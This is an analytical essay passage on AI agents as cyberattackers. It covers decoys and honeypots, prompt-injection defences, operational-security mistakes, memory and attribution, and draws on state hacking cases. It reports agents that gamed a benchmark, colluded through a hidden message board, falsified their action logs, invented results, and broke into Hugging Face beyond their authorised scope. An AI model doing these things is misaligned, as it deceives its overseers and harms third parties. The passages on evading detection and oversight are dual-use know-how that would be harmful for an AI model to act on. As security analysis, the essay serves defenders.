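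AI agents may be easier to fool than people. The security company Horizon3 reported that 21 AI models fell for decoys 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for human hackers, according to The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*. The company's chief executive, Snehal Antani, says this is because models learn from public security data and lack an organisation's internal information, such as how its network is set up. If he is right, the result may not apply to an AI working inside the organisation, which might have read that information.

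A decoy does little if the attacker has no reason to go near it. For *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) built a small records service with a debugging page that leaked a real access key, and put decoys elsewhere on the service. In both sessions that had decoys, a small model took the real key and exported the records in six requests without touching a decoy, though two sessions can only illustrate the problem.

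Ghifiardi then compared three conditions with another small model, running 20 sessions of each. With the leak open, the agent exported the records every time. With the leak closed, it failed every time. It also failed every time when a fake key replaced the real one, but in 19 of those 20 sessions it used the fake key, which let the system detect it and cut it off.

Roh and colleagues used more capable attackers and left the weaknesses open. An AI model read each web application's source code in advance and planned fake pages and credentials for it. If a visitor used one of these, or attacked a predicted weak spot, a router sent all the visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. Claude Opus 4.8 compromised the real application in 26 of 40 tasks without this defence and in 5 with it. ARTEX, running on a DeepSeek model, went from compromising 20 of 40 to none, although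 only 31 of the defended runs were valid. On 20 new tasks, it went from 15 to none.

The router typically identified ARTEX as an attacker after five or six requests, in under half a minute. In 26 of the 60 defended tasks, ARTEX's attack then succeeded against the copy. But Roh and colleagues didn't test a router that blocked the same visitors. Blocking might have protected the real applications just as well, so the experiment doesn't show that deception was necessary. The router also never had to tell one visitor from another, as it would on a busy public website.

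ARTEX's reports provide stronger evidence for deception. ARTEX presented a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs against this defence and an extended version of it. In five of those 30 runs, it also called another item a decoy in the same report. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs. The two attackers differed in model, software and instructions, so it is unclear why only ARTEX was fooled.

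Decoys have worked outside the laboratory too. From 3 October to 5 November 2026, Amazon ran decoy sensors that imitated services for accessing language models. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* reports that AI agents using ARTEX sent these decoys requests containing records of their own campaigns. A defender would learn far more from such records than that someone had touched a decoy.

Some decoys use prompt injection, hiding instructions in text that the attacking model will read and may obey. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system that disrupts attacking agents this way. The paper acknowledges that the defence depends largely on whether attackers can modify their models to avoid following such instructions. Developers also have reason to remove the weakness, since it exposes ordinary users to attack, so defenders shouldn't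 count on it lasting.

Knowledge of decoys affects human and AI attackers differently. In the Tularosa study, suspicion slowed the human red-teamers down. Cordeiro and colleagues found that AI agents identified 97 per cent of honeypots when their instructions explained the typical signs, and 19 per cent when they did not. The comparison is loose, because the red-teamers learned only that deception might be present. Still, a strategic AI adversary would have reason to look for such signs, so the informed agents are probably the better guide to its behaviour. Decoys therefore look like a good way to detect today's AI attackers, but much less certain to work on one that expects them.

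Decoys may also catch legitimate agents. In an exploratory trial by Ghifiardi, a legitimate AI agent that already had the correct key found the fake one, chose it instead and lost its access. An organisation that uses AI agents can no longer assume that its legitimate users will leave decoys alone. Ghifiardi recommends reversible responses, such as the 15-minute suspension used in the experiments.

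## Would AI agents make the mistakes that exposed state hacking groups?

Much of what the public knows about state hackers comes from their operational-security mistakes. Some hackers mixed their private lives with their work. Others reused an old name, neglected a routine precaution or sought more access than they needed. An AI agent can make one of these mistakes only if it has what the mistake requires, such as a personal account or a reason to save effort.

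### Private life leaking into work

Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) describes a group that had stolen data from 141 organisations since at least 2006. Mandiant, an American security company, traced the group to the Pudong district of Shanghai and concluded that it was Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. The report also profiles three of the hackers. According to Zero Day's *How the Infamous APT-1 Report Exposing China’s PLA Hackers Came to Be*, these profiles showed that the hackers were individuals who made foolish errors rather than a faceless army.

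Some of those errors had little to do with hacking. China blocks Facebook and Twitter, so the easiest way for APT1's members to log in was from the machines abroad that they used for attacks. Mandiant calls these logins an effective way to discover the members' identities.

One of the three called himself DOTA. Mandiant watched him register a Gmail account from a compromised machine. Google asked for a phone number to send a code to. He gave a Shanghai mobile number and entered the code within seconds, which suggests he had the phone with him.

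An AI agent doesn't message friends or carry a phone, but details of its assigned work can leak into an attack in much the same way. Wijk and colleagues report that the agent behind the main message board in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face named itself PHASEONE10841, after its test task. Some agents also contacted Hugging Face directly from an OpenAI server, and the site rejected them as bots. The server's address was only a weak clue to where the agents came from, because OpenAI's customers also run agents on its servers.

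According to Vice's *Guccifer 2.0 Was Always Sloppy*, Dutch intelligence officers reportedly got far enough into the networks of the Russian group Cozy Bear to watch its hackers at work through their office's security cameras. An AI agent has no office, but a developer that keeps transcripts can read the agent's commands and also its written reasoning, which a camera could not have recorded.

### Reuse out of convenience

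Another APT1 member called himself UglyGorilla, and Mandiant followed the name across several years:

- In January 2004 he used it on a Chinese military forum to ask whether China had "cyber troops". His profile gave his real name as JackWang.
- In October 2004 somebody used an email address containing the same name to register hugesoft.org, an internet domain that APT1 used in its attacks.
- In 2006 a user called uglygorilla uploaded a bulk-email tool to a Chinese developers' site. The account details gave the name Wang Dong.
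- In 2007 he signed a piece of malware as UglyGorilla.
- In 2011 other hackers published the user list of a security site, rootkit.com. It linked his email address to an internet address in one of APT1's Shanghai ranges.

Mandiant says such obvious links became rarer as he gained experience. But the old links were still online, and the registration of hugesoft.org was extended as late as September 2012.

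The FBI's 2018 complaint against Park Jin Hyok also relies on linked accounts. It accuses Park, a North Korean programmer, of taking part in the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and the 2017 WannaCry attack. The attackers used accounts in the name of Kim Hyon Woo, while Park used accounts belonging to a North Korean front company, Chosun Expo. According to the complaint, people had logged in to both sets of accounts from the same internet addresses, and the Chosun Expo address book included Kim Hyon Woo.

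Russian officers made a similar mistake during the 2016 US election campaign. According to *What Mueller's Latest Indictment Reveals About Russian and U.S. Spycraft*, they used the same email address to open the link-shortening account for their deceptive emails and an account with a company that leased them a server. Overlaps like this helped investigators connect operations that were supposed to look separate.

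People reuse names and accounts because new ones take effort to create and remember. An AI agent can invent a name with almost no effort, but it may still keep one so that other agents can find it. The agents on the July message board began their messages with the letters "zz", probably because the tool they used to read the board listed entries in reverse alphabetical order. OpenAI later searched its transcripts for the board's location followed by those letters, and found 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the board. Hugging Face could not have run this search because it didn't have the transcripts.

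### Careless routine

In June 2016, a supposed lone hacker called Guccifer 2.0 claimed to have broken into the Democratic National Committee, the governing body of the US Democratic Party. Whoever was behind the persona usually connected through a VPN, a service that relays traffic so that websites see the service's address instead of the user's. According to The Parallax's *For want of a VPN, Guccifer 2.0 was lost*, the security company ThreatConnect identified the VPN service but could trace the user only to one of the service's addresses in France.

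Ackerman and Poulsen (2018) reported in *‘Lone DNC Hacker’ Guccifer 2.0 Slipped Up* that the person behind Guccifer 2.0 had at least once failed to use a VPN when connecting to an American social-media company. US investigators used the exposed IP address to identify the person as an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, working at its Moscow headquarters.

That account came from an anonymous source, and Vice noted at the time that nobody had explained how investigators got from an internet address to one person. But other evidence also points to the GRU. When the Department of Justice charged 12 GRU officers, it alleged that they had used a Moscow-based server on 15 June 2016 to search for English phrases that later appeared in Guccifer 2.0's first blog post. Vice also reported that the first leaked documents contained metadata (hidden details about how a file was made)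 from a computer set to Russian. Later documents had no such traces, reportedly because a more experienced officer had taken over.

APT1 was careless about its connections for years. The group attacked through intermediate machines, mostly other people's compromised computers, to hide its location from victims. Between January 2011 and January 2013, Mandiant confirmed 1,905 logins to these machines through Remote Desktop, a program for controlling a computer from a distance. The logins came from 832 internet addresses, of which 817 were Chinese and 790 belonged to Shanghai networks. Remote Desktop also sends the user's keyboard setting automatically, and in 97 per cent of the sessions it was Simplified Chinese.

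Mandiant argued that the only alternative was that somebody had impersonated Shanghai hackers for years without a single mistake. The logins were better evidence of where the hackers were than of who employed them. The Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, agreed in 2013 that the attacks came from Pudong, but it was not yet convinced that Unit 61398 was responsible, because people in China move between the army and industry.

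In 2020 the Iranian group Charming Kitten left a server open to outsiders. IBM's security researchers reported finding about 40 gigabytes of its files there, including nearly five hours of video. Some of the recordings showed operators how to take data from email accounts they had broken into.

An AI agent is less likely than a human hacker to forget to turn on a VPN for one session, because software can start it before every connection. But a wrong setting would expose every session. Agents have already been careless about where they keep files. OpenAI linked its own agents to the Hugging Face break-in partly because the agents had left stolen Hugging Face credentials among files in a third party's account.

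### Overreach

In the SolarWinds campaign, which the US government attributed to Russian intelligence, hackers hid a backdoor in updates to a widely used network-management program. One victim was the security company FireEye. Its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, later said the intruders had logged in as an employee and registered a second device for approving that person's logins. FireEye's security staff noticed the device and asked the employee, who had not registered it. The investigation that followed led to the discovery of the tampered updates in December 2020.

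The extra device helped FireEye notice an intrusion that nobody had known about, whereas the reused names, linked accounts and missing VPN mainly helped investigators identify people, sometimes years later. UglyGorilla's first known trace was nine years old when Mandiant published it.

Overreach requires only an aim and persistence, and AI agents can have both. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents twice drew attention to themselves this way, first by overloading the company's internal software store and later by breaking into its infrastructure. OpenAI had trained the main model to persist, which probably made overreach more likely.

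### Errors that AI agents have already made

AI agents also make mistakes that have no close equivalent among the human cases. Anthropic reported that in the GTG-1002 campaign of 2025, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The human operators therefore had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

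The July 2026 agents misunderstood how OpenAI would score them. Within hours of the board's creation, they worked out how the benchmark generated the flags they had to retrieve, so they could produce the right answer for any task. But they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that a scoring model would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness.

OpenAI was running no such check, but the agents spent days trying to get past one and broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out more about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents could have achieved a perfect score by submitting the flags they had worked out, so the intrusion was unnecessary even for cheating on the test.

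Some agents also set off their own alarms. One proposed a "trip-wire", a script that would message the board whenever a process read the flag file. The script was meant to reveal how the scorer worked by sending these messages after the agents had submitted their answers and stopped running. Several of the first agents to try it triggered the alarm by touching the file themselves, and apologised to the others. These false alarms went only to other agents, so they did not alert any defenders, but they show that agents capable of breaking into a company could still be careless in a simple test.

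Other experiments ended the agents' own runs. One agent tried to force its machine to restart and never reported back, and other agents then warned the board not to repeat the test. In another case, seven agents stopped within five minutes, apparently while testing a way to falsify their records, though the investigators didn't confirm the cause.

When Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July, at least one saw an error message, decided that the service was probably overloaded and planned to wait for it to recover. Other agents noticed that their credentials no longer worked. A human intruder would probably have considered whether defenders had discovered the attack.

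The agents were also open about their intentions in their reasoning. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra." Another acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure went beyond the task, but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Several planned to falsify the record of their actions and described the plan in the same transcript. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, all of them obvious.

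An agent's reasoning leaves a record that a human hacker's private thoughts don't, but only the developer, or someone it gives access to, can read it. OpenAI didn't read the July agents' reasoning in time to stop the attack, though the reasoning later helped explain it.

### Will better models stop making these errors?

These errors might be temporary, since AI models are improving quickly. Human hackers such as UglyGorilla and Guccifer 2.0 also improved, but their earlier traces remained. A more capable AI could avoid some of the July agents' errors, but whether it makes the others depends on how developers train and test it.

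False alarms caused by clumsy testing should become rarer. The July agents improved within days, and by early on 11 July one of their trip-wires had sent back the beginning of the command that ran the real scorer. The agents made this progress as a group, by sharing results, but a more capable single agent might also test such a script more carefully before using it.

Invented results may be harder to eliminate. Claude produced them in 2025, and in August 2026 an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol invented differences between two sets of transcripts while helping Wijk and colleagues with their investigation. So almost a year of progress had not ended the problem, although nobody has compared the two models' error rates on the same work. Training could be part of the cause, because a model may learn to claim success it hasn't had if its developer rewards reports of success without being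 able to check them all. An attacker misled by its own reports would waste time, and if it tried passwords that don't work, it would leave failed logins for defenders to find.

An agent's wrong beliefs about checks depend partly on what it can find out. A more capable agent might have questioned whether the imaginary check existed, but it couldn't have been sure without access to OpenAI's settings. Submitting an answer would have taught it little, because submission ended the episode. Developers can preserve some of this uncertainty by keeping their checks secret, though this carries a risk. Expecting to be checked might deter a cautious agent, but in July 2026 it led agents that were already cheating to carry out a much larger attack.

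The agents may have written their plans openly as a direct result of training. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish its models for what they write in their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may therefore have learned to ignore the possibility that a scorer would read it. They also consider a simpler explanation, that the agents inferred from the benchmark paper or general knowledge that scorers don't look at reasoning.

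If training causes models to write down incriminating plans, greater ability alone may not end the habit, but a change in training could. If a developer punished incriminating reasoning, the model might stop writing down its plans but still carry them out, and defenders would lose one of their best sources of evidence about its intentions. A strategic AI adversary that knew its developer read its reasoning would also have a motive to write less openly, whatever its training had rewarded.

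More capable agents might even overreach more, because they can gain access to more systems and cause larger disruptions. But they might also judge more accurately which actions would attract attention. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether developers reward agents for stopping when a task is impossible or only for finishing it.

### The groups that never slipped

The known cases can make mistakes look inevitable. Securosis' *Mandiant Verifies, but Don't Expect the Floodgates to Open* argued in 2013 that people working at scale never have perfect operational security, so defenders can always track them to some degree. Arithmetic supports part of this claim. If each operation independently has a 1 per cent chance of a mistake that identifies the group, a group that carries out 200 operations has only about a 13 per cent chance of avoiding every such mistake (0.99^200).

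APT1 and Guccifer 2.0 show how mistakes can expose state hackers, but how often that happens is unknown. The known cases can't be used to estimate it because they include only groups that made mistakes and were then publicly exposed. They leave out groups that never made an identifying mistake, even if defenders noticed some of their intrusions. They also leave out groups whose mistakes nobody has found and groups that intelligence services have identified but not named in public.

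Mistakes also add up differently for an AI because many instances of one model may share the same weakness, which means their mistakes are not independent. If the weakness affects most instances, somebody will probably notice it soon, but if training has removed it, thousands of operations may pass without that mistake.

The agents in the July attack may also have been unusually easy to expose. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often thought about avoiding automated security checks but rarely about avoiding detection by people. The investigators caution that their scans might have missed stronger examples.

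Researchers can reduce this bias for AI agents in a way they can't for state groups. They can run the same model many times on a test network, record every action independently, and count its mistakes in both the runs that defenders caught and the runs they missed. This would measure the model's error rate under those conditions. That rate would be a less reliable guide to a strategic adversary, which might recognise the test and behave differently.

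## Can an AI without lasting memory match the tradecraft of an experienced team?

Over ten years, a hacking group gains general skill, which an AI model may already have from its training. The group also builds up a history of its own: the tools it has written, what it has learned about particular targets, and what went wrong on earlier operations. An AI agent starts each episode without such a history unless a record of it survives somewhere the agent can read.

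### What an experienced group keeps

Sandworm, a unit of Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, attacked Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016. In the first attack, its operators took over control-room computers and opened circuit breakers by hand. In the second, they used Industroyer, a custom program that could send commands directly to the grid's equipment. To write it, they had to learn the specialised protocols this equipment uses, which most hackers never need. The group later built a successor, Industroyer2, so the work remained useful long after the 2016 attack.

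The lessons hacking groups learn from being caught are harder to observe, because the groups stop leaving the evidence that gave them away. In one rare visible case, Russian-language metadata disappeared from Guccifer 2.0's later documents.

### Habits that analysts recognise and attackers forge

The tools and methods a group reuses also make it recognisable. An attacker can therefore plant another group's traces, as Sandworm did in its attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea.

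The malware, Olympic Destroyer, was a wiper, a program that destroys data. Its code resembled that of several known groups. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) concluded within days that nobody could be identified from the resemblances and that the odd mixture might be deliberate.

Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, compared the wiper with malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group. Both erased files by overwriting them with zeros in 4,096-byte blocks, a similarity that Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, called no more than a weak link. But the wiper also contained the same "Rich header" as the Lazarus samples. Microsoft's programming tools add this block of data to a program to record which tools built it. According to SecurityWeek, no other file in Kaspersky's database had that header. IT-Online reports that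 the match, together with similar tactics, techniques and procedures, initially led the researchers to blame Lazarus.

They changed their minds after visiting an affected site in South Korea, where the motives and some of the TTPs did not fit Lazarus. They then checked the header against the program and found that it was unrelated to the code it was attached to. Securelist concluded that the attackers had deliberately copied it. Vitaly Kamluk of Kaspersky said that, as far as the company knew, nobody had used this kind of evidence for attribution before. He thought the attackers had expected somebody to find the header and had relied on the forgery being hard to prove.

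Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* left open who was responsible. It noted that the attackers had used a VPN service and a hosting company that Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group also known as APT28, had also used. According to CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, the UK government blamed Russia in October 2020. APT28 belongs to a different GRU unit from Sandworm, so even the traces not known to be forged pointed to the right agency but apparently the wrong unit.

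The Olympic Destroyer case shows that forging a header is much easier than making a whole operation fit another country's motives and methods. The false trail also didn't end the investigation. Afifi-Sabet reports in *Olympic Destroyer malware that plagued the Winter Olympics has returned* that the malware reappeared after the Games and that Kaspersky's researchers planned to keep tracking it.

### Where an AI's knowledge is stored

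An AI agent can draw on knowledge from its weights, its context (the text of the task so far) and notes kept outside the model. Each can hold different kinds of tradecraft.

| Store | Who can use it | How long it lasts | Tradecraft it can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every instance of the model | Until the developer retrains or retires the model | General techniques, judgement, habits from training |
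| Context | One instance | Until the episode ends | Details of the current target, results of recent attempts |
| Outside notes | Any agent that can find and read them | Until somebody deletes them | Stolen credentials, maps of a network, custom tools, warnings |

The weights stay fixed during a run, so if an agent discovers that an action sets off an alarm, other instances don't learn this unless the agent leaves a note or the developer uses the episode in training. Training can also create unintended habits. OpenAI says that it meant its agents to work in isolation in most training and testing, but let them delegate work and communicate in some cases. In May and June 2026, during training runs for several research models, agents began using an improvised message board. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, traces the breach to 7 May.

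An AI's context provides enough memory for many single intrusions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 often ran for days, and their transcripts could reach many millions of tokens (words or fragments of words). But context alone can't carry anything from one campaign to the next.

Notes may be more useful to an AI than to a human team. A recruit who reads a veteran's notes still lacks the veteran's experience, while a new instance of a model has the same weights as the instance that wrote the notes and lacks only the facts. Wijk and colleagues found some support for this in the July attack, where agents often seemed to understand messages that contained too little information to make sense on their own. The investigators suggest this may be because the agents were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

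Lessons from being caught are the hardest to preserve, because an agent must realise that defenders have found it and write this down before somebody switches it off. When Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents, one reported on the message board that a stolen credential had stopped working. It gave no cause, so a later reader would not have learned that the defenders had responded. Human groups can also read what security companies publish about them, and future models may similarly learn from public accounts of the July attack if developers include them in training data.

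### The message board as memory

The organiser of the main board in the July attack put its first request for help in the name of a folder in Artifactory, OpenAI's internal software store, where other agents could read it. About ten hours later, a new agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget joined the board and asked for the organiser's notes.

The organiser decided that the newcomer could take over its research, and posted a compressed file of findings and current projects. In its reasoning, the newcomer called the organiser its "predecessor". It learned from the file that another agent had already inspected a piece of source code, so it skipped that step. It later sent hundreds of assignments to other agents.

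In the handover, the organiser also passed on its mistaken belief in a check on how agents obtained their answers, and the successor directed much of its work towards getting past this imaginary check. Notes kept outside the model therefore preserve false beliefs as well as discoveries, and a successor with the same weights may be no better at spotting the errors.

The history of the agents' mailboxes helps to distinguish what came from the weights from what came from the notes. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a folder where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent found the main list too crowded and had the same idea. Wijk and colleagues believe that it didn't know of the earlier attempt, so two instances with the same weights had apparently reached the same solution without any shared memory of it. Later on 10 July, an agent looked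 at a mailbox that another had created seven minutes before and copied the design, which required the board. By the end of 13 July, about 19,500 messages had used mailboxes.

OpenAI had unintentionally run a similar test a few days earlier. When it replaced the compromised copy of Artifactory on 6 July, it says it also erased all the messages on the board that agents were then using. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by 17:00 the next day agents had created a new board. About six hours later the organiser, unaware of it, started the main one. Agents still tended to leave notes, even though the erasure had removed what earlier agents had learned. The design of the tests probably contributed to the new boards too, since agents again had impossible tasks and a shared software store.

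A human group that lost its server would still remember much of what had been on it. The agents launched after 7 July had no such memory. Individual agents came and went, and mainly the tendency to build such boards lasted from May to July, although Forlini's statement that the agents "worked together for months" before the attack suggests a team with a continuous membership. Deleting an AI's outside notes may therefore set it back further than the same loss would a human team. But defenders would have to find all the copies, and the next instances could start collecting notes again at once.

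The board also protected agents from losing their memory mid-run. Their machines sometimes reset, which returned an agent's own memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board intact, so agents seem to have saved backups of their notes there. They also compared reports to find the cause of the resets. An early theory was that the machines were short of computer memory, but agents then reported resets on machines that had plenty. One agent announced a schedule on very little evidence, and others soon found it was wrong. Some agents hurried an experiment because they believed another agent's false forecast. This resembles how a human team learns about an unfamiliar network, including the bad guesses, although it took days rather than months.

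More agents found the board after 13 July and adopted a method of signing messages that earlier agents had introduced that morning to prevent impersonation. Wijk and colleagues did not study this later group because it fell outside the dates they had agreed with OpenAI. Nearly all the activity they studied took place within about a week, and the main board was on a system that OpenAI ran. This evidence shows that agents can pass knowledge to one another through notes, but not that notes could sustain a campaign for years while defenders tried to find and remove them.

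### The record that outside memory leaves

OpenAI copied the main board on 20 July and gave the investigators about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. By matching messages to transcripts, Wijk and colleagues could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it. They could follow an idea from the agent that proposed it to the agents that tried it, which would be difficult with a human team whose members talk in an office.

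The record had gaps, partly because agents also exchanged files through an outside service and datasets on Hugging Face. The investigators identified 5,855 files on the board and could decode 4,489 of them, but opened or ran far fewer. Some agents tried to edit or delete messages. The investigators saw no attempt succeed, but by 19 July, the day before OpenAI made its copy, agents had gained enough access to make deletion feasible.

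A record helps only people who can access it and understand what it means. Hugging Face could not read the board during the attack. OpenAI's responders had found an earlier board in June but, Axios reports, let the test continue.

A strategic AI adversary would have reason to keep fewer notes, or to keep them where its developer is unlikely to look. But an adversary that writes little down has to relearn more in each episode, and defenders who can't find its notes might still notice the relearning. For example, a new instance that doesn't know which machines matter will have to scan the network again.

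### One model playing five groups

*Synthetic APTs*, the June 2026 experiment by Balassone and colleagues, gives a rough idea of how much tradecraft a model can show with no history of its own. Claude Opus 4.6 played the hacking groups APT28, APT29 and Sandworm from Russia, APT41 from China, and Lazarus from North Korea. Each of the five attacked each of two simulated networks twice, once with Opus 4.6 defending and once with a smaller model, alias2-mini, for a total of 20 runs.

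The defending model had 30 minutes to prepare before the attack, and a run lasted about six hours in total. The attackers received a starting point, a description of the group they were to play, and an instruction to save everything they learned in files for their teammates. They therefore had written notes to consult, but only from that run.

| | Enterprise network | Military network |
|---|---|---|
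| Size and layout | About 20 machines, easy to move between | About 15 machines, in separated segments |
| Runs classed as compromised | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Machines taken when Opus 4.6 defended | 2 to 8, average 4.6 | None |
| Machines taken when alias2-mini defended | 6 to 12, average 9.8 | None in four runs, 2 in the other |

One of the attacker's wins is doubtful, because the paper's definition of a compromise requires control of the whole domain (the system that manages a network's accounts) or of at least three machines. In that run, on an enterprise network, the attacker playing Sandworm took only two firewalls, and the defender kept it out of the rest. By contrast, the paper counts a military run in which the attacker also took two machines as a successful defence, partly because the breach came after the defender's session had ended. Reclassifying the enterprise run would still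 leave nine clear compromises against none.

The layout of the network mattered more than which group the model was playing. On the enterprise network, several systems, including the security tools, still had preset passwords, and attackers with a foothold could easily move to other machines. On the military network, the barriers between segments stopped them, even though some attackers tried more than 50,000 passwords. Changing the preset passwords before the attack helped the defenders more than detecting the attacker quickly. In one run, the defender noticed the attack after about 8 minutes and still lost all 12 machines the attacker targeted, including the defender's own.

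A model with no experience of a weakly protected network can evidently break into it within hours. But the paper also reports that all five imitations lacked entry through targeted phishing, custom malware, encrypted command channels and the removal of traces. Experienced groups are known for these techniques, some of which take a long time to develop. The instructions for APT29 described operations lasting months or years, which no agent could have imitated in six hours.

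The model might be incapable of the missing skills, or it might not have needed them. An attacker that can log in with a preset password has little reason to write custom malware. An earlier study by some of the same researchers suggests that time matters. With no defender, an AI attacker eventually took over the whole military network, but it needed about 48 hours over several sessions, compared with about 4 hours for the enterprise network. Knowledge carried over between sessions may have helped it succeed, but the absence of a defender is at least as likely an explanation.

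Nobody put a human team on the same networks, so the experiment cannot show that the model matched one. A fairer test would give the AI and a human team several weeks each and let the network's owners fix whatever they discovered. It would also run the AI with and without its notes from earlier sessions, to measure how much the notes contributed.

### Does attribution by TTPs collapse?

The paper is subtitled "the Collapse of TTP-Based Attribution", and its argument has two parts. The first is impersonation, meaning that an AI can copy a documented group well enough for analysts to mistake it for the real one. The second, which has better evidence, is convergence, meaning that AI attackers behave so alike that analysts cannot tell who is using them.

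The case for impersonation rests on precision, the share of techniques used in the enterprise runs that appear in the assigned group's public profile. Precision was 80 per cent for APT29 (33 of 41 techniques) and 55 per cent for Lazarus (21 of 38). These figures are less impressive than they sound because the profiles overlap a great deal. All five include attacking a public-facing application, running commands in PowerShell (a standard Windows tool), finding passwords in files and logging in to other machines over SSH. An agent that used only these four techniques would score 100 per cent for any of the five groups.

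Comparing each run with the other four profiles too would show whether the match was specific to the assigned group. If the runs that imitated Lazarus matched APT28's profile just as well, the 55 per cent would be weak evidence of a resemblance to Lazarus in particular. The paper reports only how well each run matched its own group. It also reports that the agents used just 4 to 34 per cent of the techniques in their assigned profiles that the networks allowed, and concludes that their traces "bear little resemblance to their assigned profiles". That is hard to reconcile with the claim that analysts could mistake them for the real groups.

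The researchers supplied the profiles, including example commands, so the experiment tested whether somebody could get an imitation on request. The little effort this took is a concern. But no analysts examined the traces to judge who was responsible, so the experiment didn't test whether the imitation would deceive anyone. In the Olympic Destroyer case, an exact match misled experts until they compared it with the rest of the evidence, which suggests that an imitation might deceive analysts at first. An imitation of Lazarus that lacked the group's custom malware would give them similar grounds for doubt.

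There is more evidence that the agents converged on similar methods, whichever group they were playing. All 20 runs began with the same scanning and password guessing. The paper's own results also weaken its claim that differences appeared later in the attacks. It treats a method of extracting password data from the central login server as characteristic of the agents playing APT29, but an agent playing Sandworm used it too. It also associates tampering with a Linux login system to capture passwords with APT41, although an agent playing APT28 did the same.

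In 8 of the 10 enterprise runs, the attackers turned Velociraptor, the defenders' management tool, into a command channel. This may reflect a general habit of the model, or it may reflect the network, where Velociraptor had preset passwords and gave its user control over many machines. A human intruder might well have chosen it too. It's impossible to tell which explanation is right without testing human attackers or a different network.

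The sample is also small, with one attacking model and two runs for each group on each network. The attacking model itself drafted the reports that matched its actions to known techniques, though a person then checked them against the logs. In a preliminary repeat on different software, distinctive patterns appeared for two of the five groups, APT28 and APT29. The paper's authors include the developers of that software.

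The paper declares no competing interests, but most of its authors work for Alias Robotics, which developed the attack software and alias2-mini and supplies that model to governments. Another author works for the company that provided the networks. A firm that sells AI for cyber operations may benefit from the claim that AI can now operate like a state group. Still, the paper openly reports results that don't help sell such AI, including that dividing up a network protected it better than AI-driven detection did.

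Attribution seldom depends on TTPs alone, so it would still be possible even if TTPs converged completely. Mandiant traced APT1 partly through login addresses and personal accounts, and Kaspersky changed its view of Olympic Destroyer after an on-site investigation. A recognisable style of attack played little part in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI learned it was responsible from credentials that had already been cancelled (Willison, 2026).

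If human groups begin using the same few models, analysts will probably learn less from their techniques about which group was responsible. With a strategic AI adversary, though, analysts mainly need to identify the model, and habits that persist under five different identities might help them do that. To test this, researchers would need to run several models on the same networks and see whether each leaves a distinct pattern.

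## What does an AI depend on in place of a sponsor?

When investigators identify a state hacking group, they usually identify its sponsor too, so other governments know whom to bargain with or threaten. A state supplies its hackers with at least five things, each of which can expose the group or give others leverage over it.

| What a state supplies | What it can expose | Leverage it creates | Nearest counterpart for an AI |
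|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Contracts, bills, payrolls | The state can stop paying | Money or accounts that cover computing costs |
| Premises | Office addresses, internet connections | The state can close the office | Machines able to run the model |
| Legal protection | The country that shelters the group | Other states can charge members and arrest those who travel | None needed, since nobody can arrest an AI |
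| Tools | Code shared by groups with the same supplier | The supplier can withdraw them | The model's weights, access credentials |
| Tasking | Targets that point to whoever benefits | The state can call an operation off | An operator's instructions, or an aim of the AI's own |

### Paperwork and named officers

When a state hires a company to hack for it, the company has to agree prices, send bills and keep its staff, which produces documents that somebody can leak. In February 2024, somebody posted on GitHub, the code-sharing site, internal files from i-Soon, a private Chinese company that hacked for state agencies. The files included contracts, sales material and chats in which employees complained about their pay. An AI agent earns no wages, so it won't leave complaints about pay, but whoever runs it will have billing and computing records.

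Indictments put pressure on individuals. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* recounts that in 2014 the US Justice Department charged five hackers with commercial espionage. They belonged to Unit 61398, the Chinese army unit that Mandiant had linked to APT1. In 2018 the department charged the 12 GRU officers over the US election operation and, separately, the North Korean programmer Park Jin Hyok. China, Russia and North Korea were unlikely to hand these people over, so the charges would probably not lead to trials. But the accused could no longer travel freely, and their employers knew that investigators could identify their staff by name.

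### Did pressure on China work?

The United States also pressured the Chinese government directly. According to SecurityWeek, President Obama signed an order authorising sanctions, and his administration was reportedly preparing to impose some on China. In September 2015, he and President Xi Jinping agreed not to conduct cyber espionage for economic gain. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying on governments.

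FireEye's *Red Line Drawn*, published in June 2016, is the main evidence on what happened next. The Diplomat's *Are Chinese Cyberattacks Against US Targets in Decline?* (2016) reports that the company counted 262 successful intrusions by 72 suspected China-based groups, 182 of them against American targets. Monthly intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). FireEye had tracked about 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013. Between September 2015 and June 2016 it saw 13 break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan, though this is a narrower measure than the number of groups tracked.

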